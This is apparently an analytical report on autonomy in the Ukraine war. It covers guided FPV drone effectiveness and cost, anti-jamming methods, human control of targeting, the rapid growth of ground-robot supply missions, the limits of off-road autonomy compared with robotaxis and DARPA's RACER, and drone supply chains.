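The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Forty crash, lose contact on the way or find nothing to attack. The other 60 lock on to a target, and 45 of them hit. The success rate is 75% for drones that locked on, but 45% for all drones launched. If the published figures for guided drones leave out the early losses and the figures for ordinary drones include them, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of guidance.

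Still, guidance doesn't have to work very well to be worth buying. A basic radio FPV costs about $350, and The Fourth Law's cheapest guidance module costs $150. At a 15% success rate, an army spends about $2,300 on ordinary drones for each hit. With the module, each drone costs $500, so at a 45% success rate each hit costs about $1,100. The module pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 15% to 22%. This may be why armies buy guidance without careful tests, and why Ukrainian units stopped paying for the 2024 kits, which often brought no improvement.

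Azhnyuk wants the industry to adopt standard tests, like those for language models, so that buyers can compare systems. He presumably expects his own products to do well, but buyers do need them. Lange (2026), a military technology writer who tests such products, says that most demonstrations of interceptor drones bring down few targets or none. This shows that a company's best videos can be misleading. It is not strong evidence against guided FPVs, because hitting a small drone at high speed is much harder than hitting a truck.

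### The claim that nine in ten attacks fail

The claim that about nine in ten explosive drones fail because of jamming or range probably comes from a Russian soldier. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, apparently from 2023, cites an interview in the Russian newspaper Izvestia with Turok, the commander of an anti-drone unit near Bakhmut. He said that only "10 out of 100 drones" reached their targets, and credited Russian jamming and high ground that blocked the pilots' signals.

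Turok was describing one part of the front, and he had a reason to exaggerate because stopping drones was his job. But his figure is close to what Ukrainian operators told CSIS, which is that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed only 10% to 15% of the time. CSIS also blames pilots' mistakes, bad weather and moving targets for the failures, so jamming is only part of the explanation.

Ukraine's jamming units make similar claims. The 7th Air Assault Corps says in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses "up to 95%" of enemy drones, though this may describe its best results rather than a typical day.

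Jamming is an important cause of drone failure, but removing it would not make most attacks succeed. Fibre-optic drones offer a rough test of this, because their pilots control them through a cable that jammers cannot affect. Army Technology says that these drones still reportedly fail to hit their targets as much as 80% of the time, and that some drones never find a suitable target.

### Keeping the pilot connected

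Armies can also counter jamming by protecting the link between drone and operator, so jamming does not force them to adopt autonomy. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable that carries commands and video. In 2024, Russia became the first to use such drones in large numbers, and they helped it retake most of the land that Ukraine had captured in Russia's Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that fibre had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations.

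But the drone has to carry the whole cable, so a longer range leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries. The cable can also catch on trees or break. Price has also become a serious problem. Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, which is seven times the price of a basic radio FPV and 17 times that of the cheapest guidance module. Both sides buy most of their cable from China, but Russia depends on it more, so the increase has hurt Russian units more.

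Frequency hopping is cheaper to use over long distances. The radio keeps changing frequency, so a jammer has to spread its power over many channels. In the example above, covering 100 channels instead of one would cut the jammer's signal from 1,600 times the strength of the pilot's to 16 times. The pilot would keep control for much longer, but would still lose it close to the target.

Better radios are easier to justify on drones that return from their missions. The American company Shield AI first sent its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that can fly for 8 to 10 hours, to Ukraine in 2024. The drone relied on frequency hopping and a powerful radio link. Later that year, it passed a test against seven jammers while also using software that worked out its position without GPS. So Shield AI found some autonomy useful even on a drone with a very good radio.

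A relay drone stays high up and passes signals between the pilot and the attacking drone. It can send the pilot's commands over hills and from closer to the attacking drone. A relay 2 kilometres from the attacking drone delivers a signal 25 times as strong as an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. But the relay is another aircraft that somebody has to fly and the enemy can shoot down. Russia began using more mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, after it lost access to the Starlink satellite service in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War also reports that Russian forces use cheap fixed-wing drones as "motherships" to extend the reach of smaller ones beyond 25 kilometres.

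Satellite positioning can sometimes work despite jamming as well. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers think better satellite equipment is responsible. A bomb aimed at fixed coordinates has no pilot and does not need to search for a target, so a better receiver may be all it needs.

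Armies use these methods alongside terminal guidance because they solve different parts of the problem. A good radio or a relay gets the drone close enough for the pilot to choose a target, and the software guides it over the last few hundred metres, where the jammer has the advantage. Fibre is better over short distances and in woods, where trees make the software less reliable. If jamming were the only pressure, drones might not become much more autonomous than they are with terminal guidance.

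### One pilot, several drones

The shortage of soldiers creates demand for more autonomy, and would do so even without jamming. Yuriy Filatov, head of the unmanned systems department of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, told the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media that Ukraine needs systems "where one operator controls a large number" of machines (*What Tech Will Define Warfare in 2026?*).

Fibre-optic cables do little to relieve a shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs its own pilot. Terminal guidance helps only a little, because a drone that steers itself for the last 18 seconds of a ten-minute flight still occupies its pilot for 97% of the time. One person can run many drones only if the drones can navigate and search on their own. The shortage therefore gives armies a reason to automate the whole flight, while a jammer beside the target affects only the end of it.

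Euromaidan Press reports that human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once. By 2025 Ukrainian forces had flown more than 100 missions with software from Swarmer that lets a group of drones decide which should strike first and adjust if one fails. CSIS considers these small-scale experiments, because drones in a true swarm would have to communicate and adapt together much more fully. Auterion advertises a "software path to swarming" for its 50,000 new FPVs, but this is a plan for later.

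So far, autonomous guidance has reduced the time needed to train pilots more than the number of pilots needed. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV well by hand takes many hours of practice. Russia has made killing Ukrainian drone pilots a priority, so Ukraine needs to train replacements quickly. But Lange says Ukraine still employs thousands of people to fly interceptor drones, which suggests that one person controlling many drones is still unusual.

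### What a person still decides

In a typical attack with a guided FPV, a person decides to launch the drone, flies it to the area and chooses the target. The software then steers it. Janes, a defence publisher, describes the same arrangement for Auterion's kit. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, also reports that in June people were still flying Ukraine's drones by hand up to the target.

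Once a person has chosen a target, an autonomous drone can continue its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS says that Ukrainian practice allows operators to override autonomous functions, but the command has to travel over that link. If the link is down, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the targeted tank.

With long-range drones, people make more of the decisions before launch. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that each mission has a plan of 15 to 20 pages. The drone flies parts of the route itself, but when CSIS did its research, a person mostly controlled the final approach.

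The drones that attack supply routes are harder to classify. Axe writes that Hornets "autonomously hunt" for trucks, which could mean that the drone chooses a truck and attacks it, or that it searches the road and a person approves the attack. It is also unclear whether a person approves attacks by the new Russian drones that recognise targets on board. Euromaidan Press described an earlier group of Russian drones that could identify military vehicles on highways but also carried mobile-phone modems, so somebody may have been watching.

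After more than a dozen interviews, Euromaidan Press concluded in its later article that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard known as Walrus, said that both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. Both statements could be true if the first is about dependable weapons and the second includes prototypes. The Ukrainian company ZIR System, for example, is developing software that would make a drone an autonomous weapon, able to find and attack targets within a set area without any communication.

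Commanders have reason to be cautious about letting drones choose targets near the front, because Russia and Ukraine both use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and a drone could easily attack its own side. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, said in 2025 that units generally avoided AI targeting near the front and used it mostly against fixed targets 40 to 120 kilometres away. Valle doubts that armies want full autonomy. Recognising people is riskier still, because a soldier may be surrendering and a civilian may look like a soldier. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that SkyFall is quietly testing software that can pick out people.

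It is very hard to tell from the outside how much a drone does by itself. This can depend on the owner's settings, as with Anduril's Altius. Ukrainian companies encrypt their autonomy software to stop Russia copying it, so a captured drone may reveal little. Videos of attacks don't help much, since a box around a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program selected the truck. Descriptions by officials and companies don't help much either, because Ukrainians often call any unmanned machine "autonomous".

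An engineer at The Fourth Law told NPR that humans select the targets, and NPR's reporter saw a pilot do so during a test in a field, with a working video link. At the front, jamming may cut the video before the drone reaches its target, so the pilot may not know what it hit.

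## Why did ground robots spread at the front?

Soldiers near the front in Ukraine need water, food, ammunition and batteries, and somebody has to bring these past Russian drones. Trucks can take them only as far as distribution points in the rear. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) describes how soldiers then move the load into pickups, then onto all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry it on foot. Less cargo gets through after each transfer, and the repeated trips form patterns that Russian scouts can spot.

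FPV drones made the journey to and from the front far more dangerous. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that ordinary vehicles can effectively no longer deliver supplies, rotate troops or collect the wounded in the "kill zone" near the front. Units have scattered and dug in to survive, so they need more building materials and jamming equipment, in more places. Bidochko mentions soldiers who had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

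Ground robots now cover much of this last stretch. They typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms of cargo, one robot trip replaces about ten trips on foot. Heavy flying drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions, but a ground robot can also bring back a wounded soldier.

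### From dozens of trips to 31,000 a month

Until fairly recently, Ukrainian forces used ground robots only dozens of times a month, according to *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). Units now record the robots' trips in the Delta battlefield system, and Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, verifies them. The 2025 figures below are from Kabachynskyi, and the 2026 figures are from the defence ministry, as reported in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

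| Month | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| February 2026 | 7,960 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| April 2026 | 11,028 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| June 2026 | 16,663 |
| July 2026 | 19,935 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
| September 2026 | 28,491 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

The 2026 figures cover supply and evacuation missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine first reported a slightly higher figure for August, 25,143, in *Robots at work* (2026). By October, robots were completing one mission every 85 seconds on average.

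Some of this growth may come from better record-keeping. Units earn equipment points for successful missions, as they do for filmed strikes, so they have a good reason to log every trip. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Monthly missions also rose, but they work out at 64 per unit in January and 61 in May, so the early growth came almost entirely from more units taking part. Some of those units may have been using robots before they began to report it.

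Purchases suggest that most of the increase is real. By August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots that year, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Units had also used their points to order robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias (about $45 million).

Ukraine's army also created units for ground robots. Farrell reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for them, whereas American scouting robots in Iraq and Afghanistan never became standard equipment.

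The best explanation for the spread of ground robots at the front is that drones closed the roads, so Ukrainian commanders often could not use trucks. Fighting alone was evidently not enough to drive adoption. Ground robots were not new, yet Ukraine's made fewer than 3,000 trips in November 2025, almost four years into the full-scale war. American convoys in Iraq lost many soldiers to roadside bombs, but trucks could usually still get through, so the US Army could keep using them while it waited for something better.

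### What the robots do

In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the earliest heavy users, about 95% of ground robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Bidochko reports that the brigade's monthly deliveries by robot grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. At 250 kilograms a trip, 300 tons would take 1,200 trips, or about a sixth of all the missions Ukraine recorded that month, so adoption was apparently still concentrated in a few enthusiastic units.

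The brigade also says that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a colonel who puts the share at 70% in another brigade. These units have had unusual success with robots and talk about it readily, so the average across all units is probably lower.

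A shortage of armoured vehicles may have helped ground robots spread. Ukraine has only a fifth of the armoured vehicles it needs for medical evacuation, according to *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026). Commanders may therefore be using robots for some trips they would rather make in an armoured ambulance, much as they used FPV drones when they ran short of shells.

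Armed robots attract far more attention. In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it fired on Russian positions. Another armed robot reportedly held a position for about 45 days. But *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and a later attempt might succeed, but Russia can also build more drones.

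In September 2026 heavy drones dropped explosive ground robots several miles behind Russian lines, in an attack that Ukraine called Operation Vivaldi. The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine carries out first logistics mission using an amphibious UGV* reports that the soldiers who devised this method took it from idea to combat in ten days. It also reports that robots carried out over 15,700 missions and moved about 3,300 tons of cargo in the wider offensive. That averages 210 kilograms per mission, close to a normal supply load, so most of the robots must have been hauling cargo even during the offensive.

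### The rescue that took seven robots

A Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Bidochko reports that the soldier's comrades lost six ground robots trying to retrieve him. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive.

The rule for a supply trip, which compares the expected cost of sending a robot with that of sending people, also applies here. If each robot cost $20,000 (an invented price), the six lost robots cost $120,000. If the only alternative was to abandon the soldier, losing the robots to save him was worthwhile for any army that values a soldier's life at more than that.

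Compared with sending a rescue team, using the robots is worth losing them if the number of casualties they prevent, multiplied by the dollar value the army places on preventing each one, is more than $120,000.

| Expected casualties if a team of four goes instead | Weight per casualty at which the robots break even |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $12 million |
| 0.1 | $1.2 million |
| 1 | $120,000 |
| 3.4 | $35,000 |

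The last row assumes that the team would face the same odds as the robots, with a 6 in 7 chance that the enemy kills or wounds all four people. People may hide better than robots, so the true risk could be lower. But at a weight of $10 million per casualty, the robots would be a bad bargain only if the team's expected casualties were below 0.012 per rescue, or roughly one in every 83 rescues. The route was surely more dangerous than that, since six robots were lost on it.

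The commander did not know that the seventh robot would succeed, and had to decide about each robot separately. If the chance of success is *s*, the price is *P* and the weight given to the trapped soldier's life is *V*, another robot is worth sending when

*sV* > (1 − *s*)*P*

At a success rate of 1 in 7, this again requires a *V* above $120,000. The rule doesn't include money already lost, but each failure is evidence that *s* is low. If the commander now thought the chance of success was only 1 in 50, the threshold would rise to $980,000, which many armies would still accept.

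When robots are scarce, losing them also means losing supply deliveries to other soldiers, which the robots' price doesn't reflect. The rescue took place by November 2025, when Ukraine had far fewer robots in use. Six robots that each made three or four supply trips would have delivered about 4 to 7 tons, which people would have had to carry if there was no other way to deliver it. People also tell this story because it ended well, and units have less reason to publicise a rescue that they gave up after the sixth robot.

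### How robots are lost

According to Bidochko, mines, FPV drones, gunfire, broken communications and rough ground frequently destroy robots. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) adds that trenches, debris and buildings can stop them. A robot stuck in mud is usually effectively lost, since sending people to free it would defeat the purpose of using a robot.

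In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders sent a robot called Bizon to evacuate a wounded man near Pokrovsk because they thought the route was too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The round trip, about 12 kilometres each way, took 12 hours, about twice as long as a healthy person would have needed to walk it. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the man survived.

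Andrii Kopach, who commands a ground robot battalion in the Khartiia corps of Ukraine's National Guard, says that robots usually last only three or four missions on active parts of the front (InternetUA, *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ*, 2026). Robots on quieter routes must last much longer. Ukraine's robots made about 171,000 trips in the first ten months of 2026. At three or four trips each, that would have used up 43,000 to 57,000 machines, but the ministry had contracted for only about 34,000 in 2025 and the first eight months of 2026 together. One unit told the Lowy Institute that a single Termit robot made 18 trips in a month.

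Even at Kopach's loss rate, a cheap robot is worth sending. In the invented wartime example, a crewed truck costs $20,200 a trip, while a $20,000 robot that lasts three and a half trips costs about $6,200 a trip, including its operation and the harm from failures. A $200,000 robot would have to last much longer to cost less than the truck.

Some robots are designed to survive longer. The UNEX, an amphibious robot that can carry up to 1,700 kilograms, has wide tyres that spread its weight. The defence ministry says it puts less pressure on the ground than a soldier's foot, so it does not set off mines meant for vehicles. Another amphibious robot completed a supply run of more than 40 kilometres across rivers, canals and marshland without a bridge. Few civilian buyers would pay for a cargo vehicle that can cross a minefield, so the UNEX is a good example of war changing what engineers build.

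### Who does the driving

Operators steer most of these robots by remote control. In December 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers' Lives* described 20 military teams competing on a course of mud, logs and tyres near Lviv. The judges assessed the operators' skill as well as the machines.

Steering takes up a lot of soldiers' time. The Termit that made 18 trips spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. If that were typical, October's missions would have needed about 620 people steering for eight hours every day, not counting anyone who loaded or repaired the robots. The robots are probably still worth using, because one operator replaces several soldiers on foot, but the need for operators limits how far robots can relieve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, argues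 that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer. An 80% reduction would be hard to reach with one driver per robot.

In October 2026 Kopach's regiment, Lava, tested a robot that drove most of a supply route near Kharkiv by itself. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes how, before the mission, a separate system travelled along the route and scanned it with lidar, and software turned the scan into a 3D model of the ground. During the drive, the robot's cameras picked out the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose how to steer around them. The operator could adjust the route and set a speed for each section.

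The robot drove 93% of the 20 kilometres autonomously, and the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres when it came to dense vegetation. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) appears to cover the same run a month later, with a headline that slightly overstates the autonomy by claiming almost 20 kilometres "with no one steering". The crew did benefit, as Mukhina points out, because they could watch for mines and drones while the software drove. Kopach describes the operator's new job as that of a dispatcher, and the eventual aim is for one person to supervise several robots.

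Like a robotaxi, this robot relied on a map made in advance. But it needed a person once in 12 miles, while Waymo's Californian cars need remote help only about once every 200 miles. The route was also unusually suitable. Kopach says the software can currently manage an average of only 20% to 30% of typical routes, because of difficult ground and barriers.

The Ukrainian company Tencore reports a longer operation, in which its AI kit drove robots on a 17-hour route at the front. The company claims this was a world first, according to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026). In an interview published in November, Tencore had described its first combat mission, in the summer, as "maybe" the world's first. A partly autonomous supply run was still news in the autumn of 2026, when remotely controlled robots were making about 1,000 trips a day.

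### Why driving off-road is harder than flying

Flying drones can navigate more easily than ground robots because the air above the trees is mostly empty, so drifting a metre to one side rarely matters. A ground robot has to assess every metre of ground, and hazards are often hard to see. A lidar may register tall grass as a wall even though the robot could drive through it, or the grass may hide a tree stump. A puddle could be a few centimetres deep or fill a shell crater.

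Ditches are especially difficult for a low vehicle. Suppose a camera is at height *h* and a ditch of width *w* begins at distance *d*. The near edge blocks the camera's view of most of the ditch, so on the far wall it can see down to a depth of only

*hw*/*d*

From 10 metres away, a camera 1 metre above the ground can see 5 centimetres down into a ditch half a metre wide. From 3 metres it can see about 17 centimetres down, but a fast-moving robot then has little time to stop. A scan made in advance can record the ditch from close by, but something has to travel the route first to make the scan, and one new crater can make it out of date.

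Autonomy also has to work over much longer distances on the ground. Terminal guidance controls an FPV drone for perhaps the last 500 metres. If the software makes a serious mistake once every 10 kilometres on average, it will complete those 500 metres without one about 95% of the time. A ground robot with the same error rate would complete a 20-kilometre trip without help only about 14% of the time. Its mistakes can also do more harm if it is carrying a wounded soldier.

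Ground robots probably need autonomy more than flying drones do, because hills, buildings and trees easily block a radio signal to an antenna close to the ground, and a robot may need its link for hours. Militarnyi says that AI driving makes robots less dependent on a continuous connection, including Starlink. It does not yet work on most routes, so Ukrainian units use operators and accept the losses.

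### Russian ground robots

Russia also uses ground robots, including a model called Kurier. The best evidence of how many it uses comes from Ukrainian records of attacks on them. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), Ukrainian drones hit 460 robots in January 2026, 215 in March and 511 in August. The rise since March suggests that Russia is sending out more robots, though Ukraine may also have got better at finding them.

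Ukrainian officials do not agree on the total. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November. The count for one year is larger than the count for the whole war, so the two must measure different things. The higher figure counts hits, and several drones may hit the same robot.

These numbers allow a rough guess at Russian use. If each Russian robot that Ukraine hit in August had made three or four trips, the total would be 1,500 to 2,000 trips. If each had made 18, like the Termit, the total would be about 9,200, little more than a third of Ukraine's total that month. These estimates leave out robots that survived or hit mines, so the true figure could be considerably higher. Still, Ukraine probably uses ground robots more than Russia does.

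FPV drones threaten both armies' trucks, so that danger cannot explain this difference. Russia has more soldiers and may give less weight to losing them, in which case the decision rule favours robots less often. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Russia makes up for lost robots by sending troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs. Russia also lost access to Starlink in 2026, which would make it harder to steer a robot for hours over broken ground even if its commanders wanted to.

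## What do armies need that civilian users do not?

The robot that drove most of a supply route near Kharkiv by itself relied on maps made in advance, as did a Waymo taxi in San Francisco. The owners of the two vehicles otherwise want quite different things from them.

| | Robotaxi | Ground robot or FPV drone at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Mapped roads with markings and traffic rules | Ground that may have no map, or may have changed overnight |
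| Failures | Must be very rare | The army expects to lose many machines |
| Price | About $125,000, spread over years of rides | About $500 for a guided FPV, which flies once |
| Other people | Mostly cooperate | An enemy tries to deceive the sensors |
| Emissions | Lasers, radar and radio do no harm | Any of them can reveal the machine's position |
| Repair | Technicians in a depot | Soldiers in a workshop near the front |
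| Capture | The company nearly always gets the car back | The enemy may recover the machine and study it |

### How these needs change the design

A taxi company can afford expensive equipment because each car gives thousands of rides. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Waymo's newest model costs about $125,000, which is less than $3 a ride at 24 rides a day for five years. The sensors and computers should account for less than $20,000 of the price, but $20,000 would buy about 40 guided FPVs. A drone carrying that much extra equipment would cost over $20,000 per hit even if it never missed, compared with about $1,100 for a guided FPV that hits 45% of the time.

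A small drone could not lift the equipment anyway. According to Waymo (2024), its system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) reports that the company's custom chips alone perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, and that the car's liquid cooling system carries away the heat. For a drone with a given set of propellers, the power needed to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5. Suppose a 3-kilogram drone can hover for 15 minutes. Adding 3 kilograms of sensors would multiply the power needed by 2.8 and cut the flight to about five minutes, not counting the electricity the sensors use.

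Armies and civilian operators also guard against failure differently. Waymo puts two computers in each car, and either can take over if the other fails. An army can instead send several drones at the same target. If each has a 45% chance of hitting, three drones, which cost $1,500 in total, have an 83% chance of at least one hit. This assumes that the drones fail independently, but fog or a strong jammer may well stop all three. A taxi company cannot use this method, because a second car would not undo the harm done when the first one crashed.

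Size matters more at the front than in civilian use. KSE Institute says that a ground robot should be as small as possible, so that the enemy is less likely to notice it, and should keep working when damaged. But sensors on a low robot have a poorer view than those a taxi can carry on its roof.

An enemy tries to deceive autonomous vehicles and drones all the time, whereas such deception is rare on city streets. It can still affect civilians, and CSIS warns that someone could tamper with road paint or trick a car's cameras into misreading a speed sign. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) explains that software that learns from examples is not guaranteed to recognise something even slightly different from the examples it learned from. Camouflage and decoys are meant to create such differences.

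Using several kinds of sensor can make a vehicle harder to fool. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough, and Waymo's lidar and radar can check what its cameras detect. A picture of a truck painted on the ground might fool a camera, but lidar would show that it is flat. An inflatable tank could fool both, because it is also shaped like a real tank. A cheap drone usually has only a camera, so its pilot has to check what the camera shows.

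Lidar and radar also have a disadvantage in war, because an enemy can detect the pulses they send out. *M2P2* (2024), a collection of robot driving data recorded using only sensors that emit nothing, showed that such sensors could support off-road driving. Its recordings include journeys through a forest in complete darkness. But these sensors are worse at judging distance. When a robot estimates distance by comparing the views from two cameras, its error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10. A lidar's error grows much less.

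Armies need drones and vehicles they can repair themselves, which is easier with simple, standard parts. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, writing for the Snake Island Institute and the Ukrainian industry group IRON, describe military workshops that swap video transmitters, test other controllers and adapt drones every week to Russian jamming. Waymo, by contrast, designs its own chips and cameras to work closely together. This improves performance, but a military workshop could not replace one of those chips with an off-the-shelf part.

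An army has to assume the enemy will recover some of its machines. Encryption can protect the software, and designers can also keep secrets off the machine, for example by loading only the map needed for one mission. Protection for a cheap drone may not need to last long. If designs at the front change about every six weeks, a copy that takes the enemy three months to make will be outdated by the time it is finished. Software for an expensive vehicle that an army plans to keep for 20 years needs much stronger protection.

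### DARPA's off-road programme

DARPA, which staged the desert races, returned to off-road driving in 2021 with a programme called RACER. RACER aimed to produce software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle across rough country without GPS or a map of the route. It addressed the first row of the table, but not most of the others.

DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) describes trials in the Mojave Desert that March. Three teams completed more than 55 runs of about 4 to 11 miles each, some with no one aboard and a safety operator following in another vehicle. They covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours. Their average speed was 10 miles per hour and their top speed was about 25.

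The next test, in Texas in late 2023, better measured how well the software handled unfamiliar terrain. The two remaining teams had seen no sensor data from the area and had no practice runs there. Their vehicles drove more than 150 miles with no one aboard, among trees, ditches and creek crossings, at up to 30 miles per hour, and did about as well at night, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

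RACER's 10 miles per hour was slower than the 19 that Stanford's car averaged in the 2005 race, but RACER's vehicles had to find their own way around bushes and rocks, while the race followed desert tracks that the organisers had chosen. DARPA announced that people had to intervene less often but did not give the rate, which is a bigger weakness than the lower speed. *TravSUITE* (2026), which tested a different off-road system in snow, counted every intervention and listed collisions separately. The distinction is useful because better planning can often free a robot that has stopped making progress, but cannot undo a collision.

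Speed is hard to raise off-road because a faster vehicle has to spot hazards from further away. A vehicle that takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a stopping distance of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) on loose ground needs 17.5 metres to stop, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At twice the speed it needs 60 metres. From that distance, a camera 1 metre above the ground can see less than a centimetre down into a ditch half a metre wide, so the ditch is practically invisible when the vehicle needs to start braking. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale research truck that does all its computing on board, reports a limit of about 10 metres per second, above which the sensor data smears and the truck cannot detect hazards far enough ahead.

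Some off-road results also depend on help that an army might not have. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes tests in which a full-size military buggy drove over rough ground while being kept from rolling over. The software already had a 3D model of the terrain, and the buggy's only sensor combined satellite positioning, accurate to a few centimetres, with motion sensing. This is a reasonable way to study rollovers, but it provides little evidence about driving over unfamiliar ground under jamming.

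Soldiers tried RACER's vehicles towards the end of the programme. In October 2025, Army engineers used a 12-ton vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment sent smaller vehicles on long-range scouting missions in a training exercise. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) also says that teams can now retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. A robotaxi company has less need for such fast retraining because it can take months to prepare for a new city.

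These trials were promising, but they were demonstrations rather than adoption. The vehicles were closer to robotaxis than to Ukraine's cheap robots. Army Technology lists several lidars, radar, infrared cameras and a shock-proof box of electronics on each of the smaller vehicles. An army could not afford to lose one every three or four trips, and an enemy with the right detectors could pick up its lidar and radar signals.

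RACER's results therefore support a middle position on commercial software. Clif Luber and Moises Navas argued in a July 2025 report for Harvard's Belfer Center that the Pentagon should use commercial driving software by default. CSIS expects less of it to carry over to military use and thinks supply trucks will benefit first. Luber and Navas are probably right about trucks on roads well behind the front. Closer to the enemy, the software would need a different kind of map, quieter sensors and protection against deception, so the military could reuse much less of it.

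### Where the parts come from

*The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost every drone used by either side in Ukraine contains materials or parts from China. China supplies about 80% of the world market for drones with several propellers, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for RUSI based on interviews with 18 experts. This share is a result of civilian demand, but it gives the Chinese government influence over other countries' armies. In December 2024 China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio. It has also restricted exports of germanium, which thermal cameras need, and scrutinises Ukraine's purchases of motor magnets.

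Ukraine has replaced the simpler parts first. Savchii and colleagues asked component makers to estimate what share of the domestic market Ukrainian suppliers held and what share they could supply within a year.

| Component | Ukrainian share, late 2025 | Possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
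| Flight and motor-speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Motors | 12% | 50% |

The makers had a reason to be optimistic, since the study recommends giving them more government support. The pattern is still believable, because a small workshop can cut a carbon-fibre frame, but making motors and electronics takes costly machinery and specialist engineers.

Other estimates make Ukraine look more independent. Defence24 puts the Chinese share of components in Ukrainian drones at about 38% in 2025, down from 100% at the start of the war. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) reports that the share can still reach 40% at some companies. These figures are hard to reconcile with 88% of motors being imported, unless they come mostly from the more advanced makers or count parts assembled in Ukraine as Ukrainian. Savchii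 and colleagues say, for example, that Ukrainian companies build battery packs, but usually from Chinese cells, which make up about 80% of the cost. Most of the money spent on a pack counted as Ukrainian may therefore go to China.

Some companies have still moved away from Chinese parts quickly. DroneXL (2026) describes F-Drones, a Ukrainian company that started in 2023 with only Chinese parts. Within a year it was making its own frames and antennas, and by 2025 it was also making its own controllers, radio modems and video transmitters.

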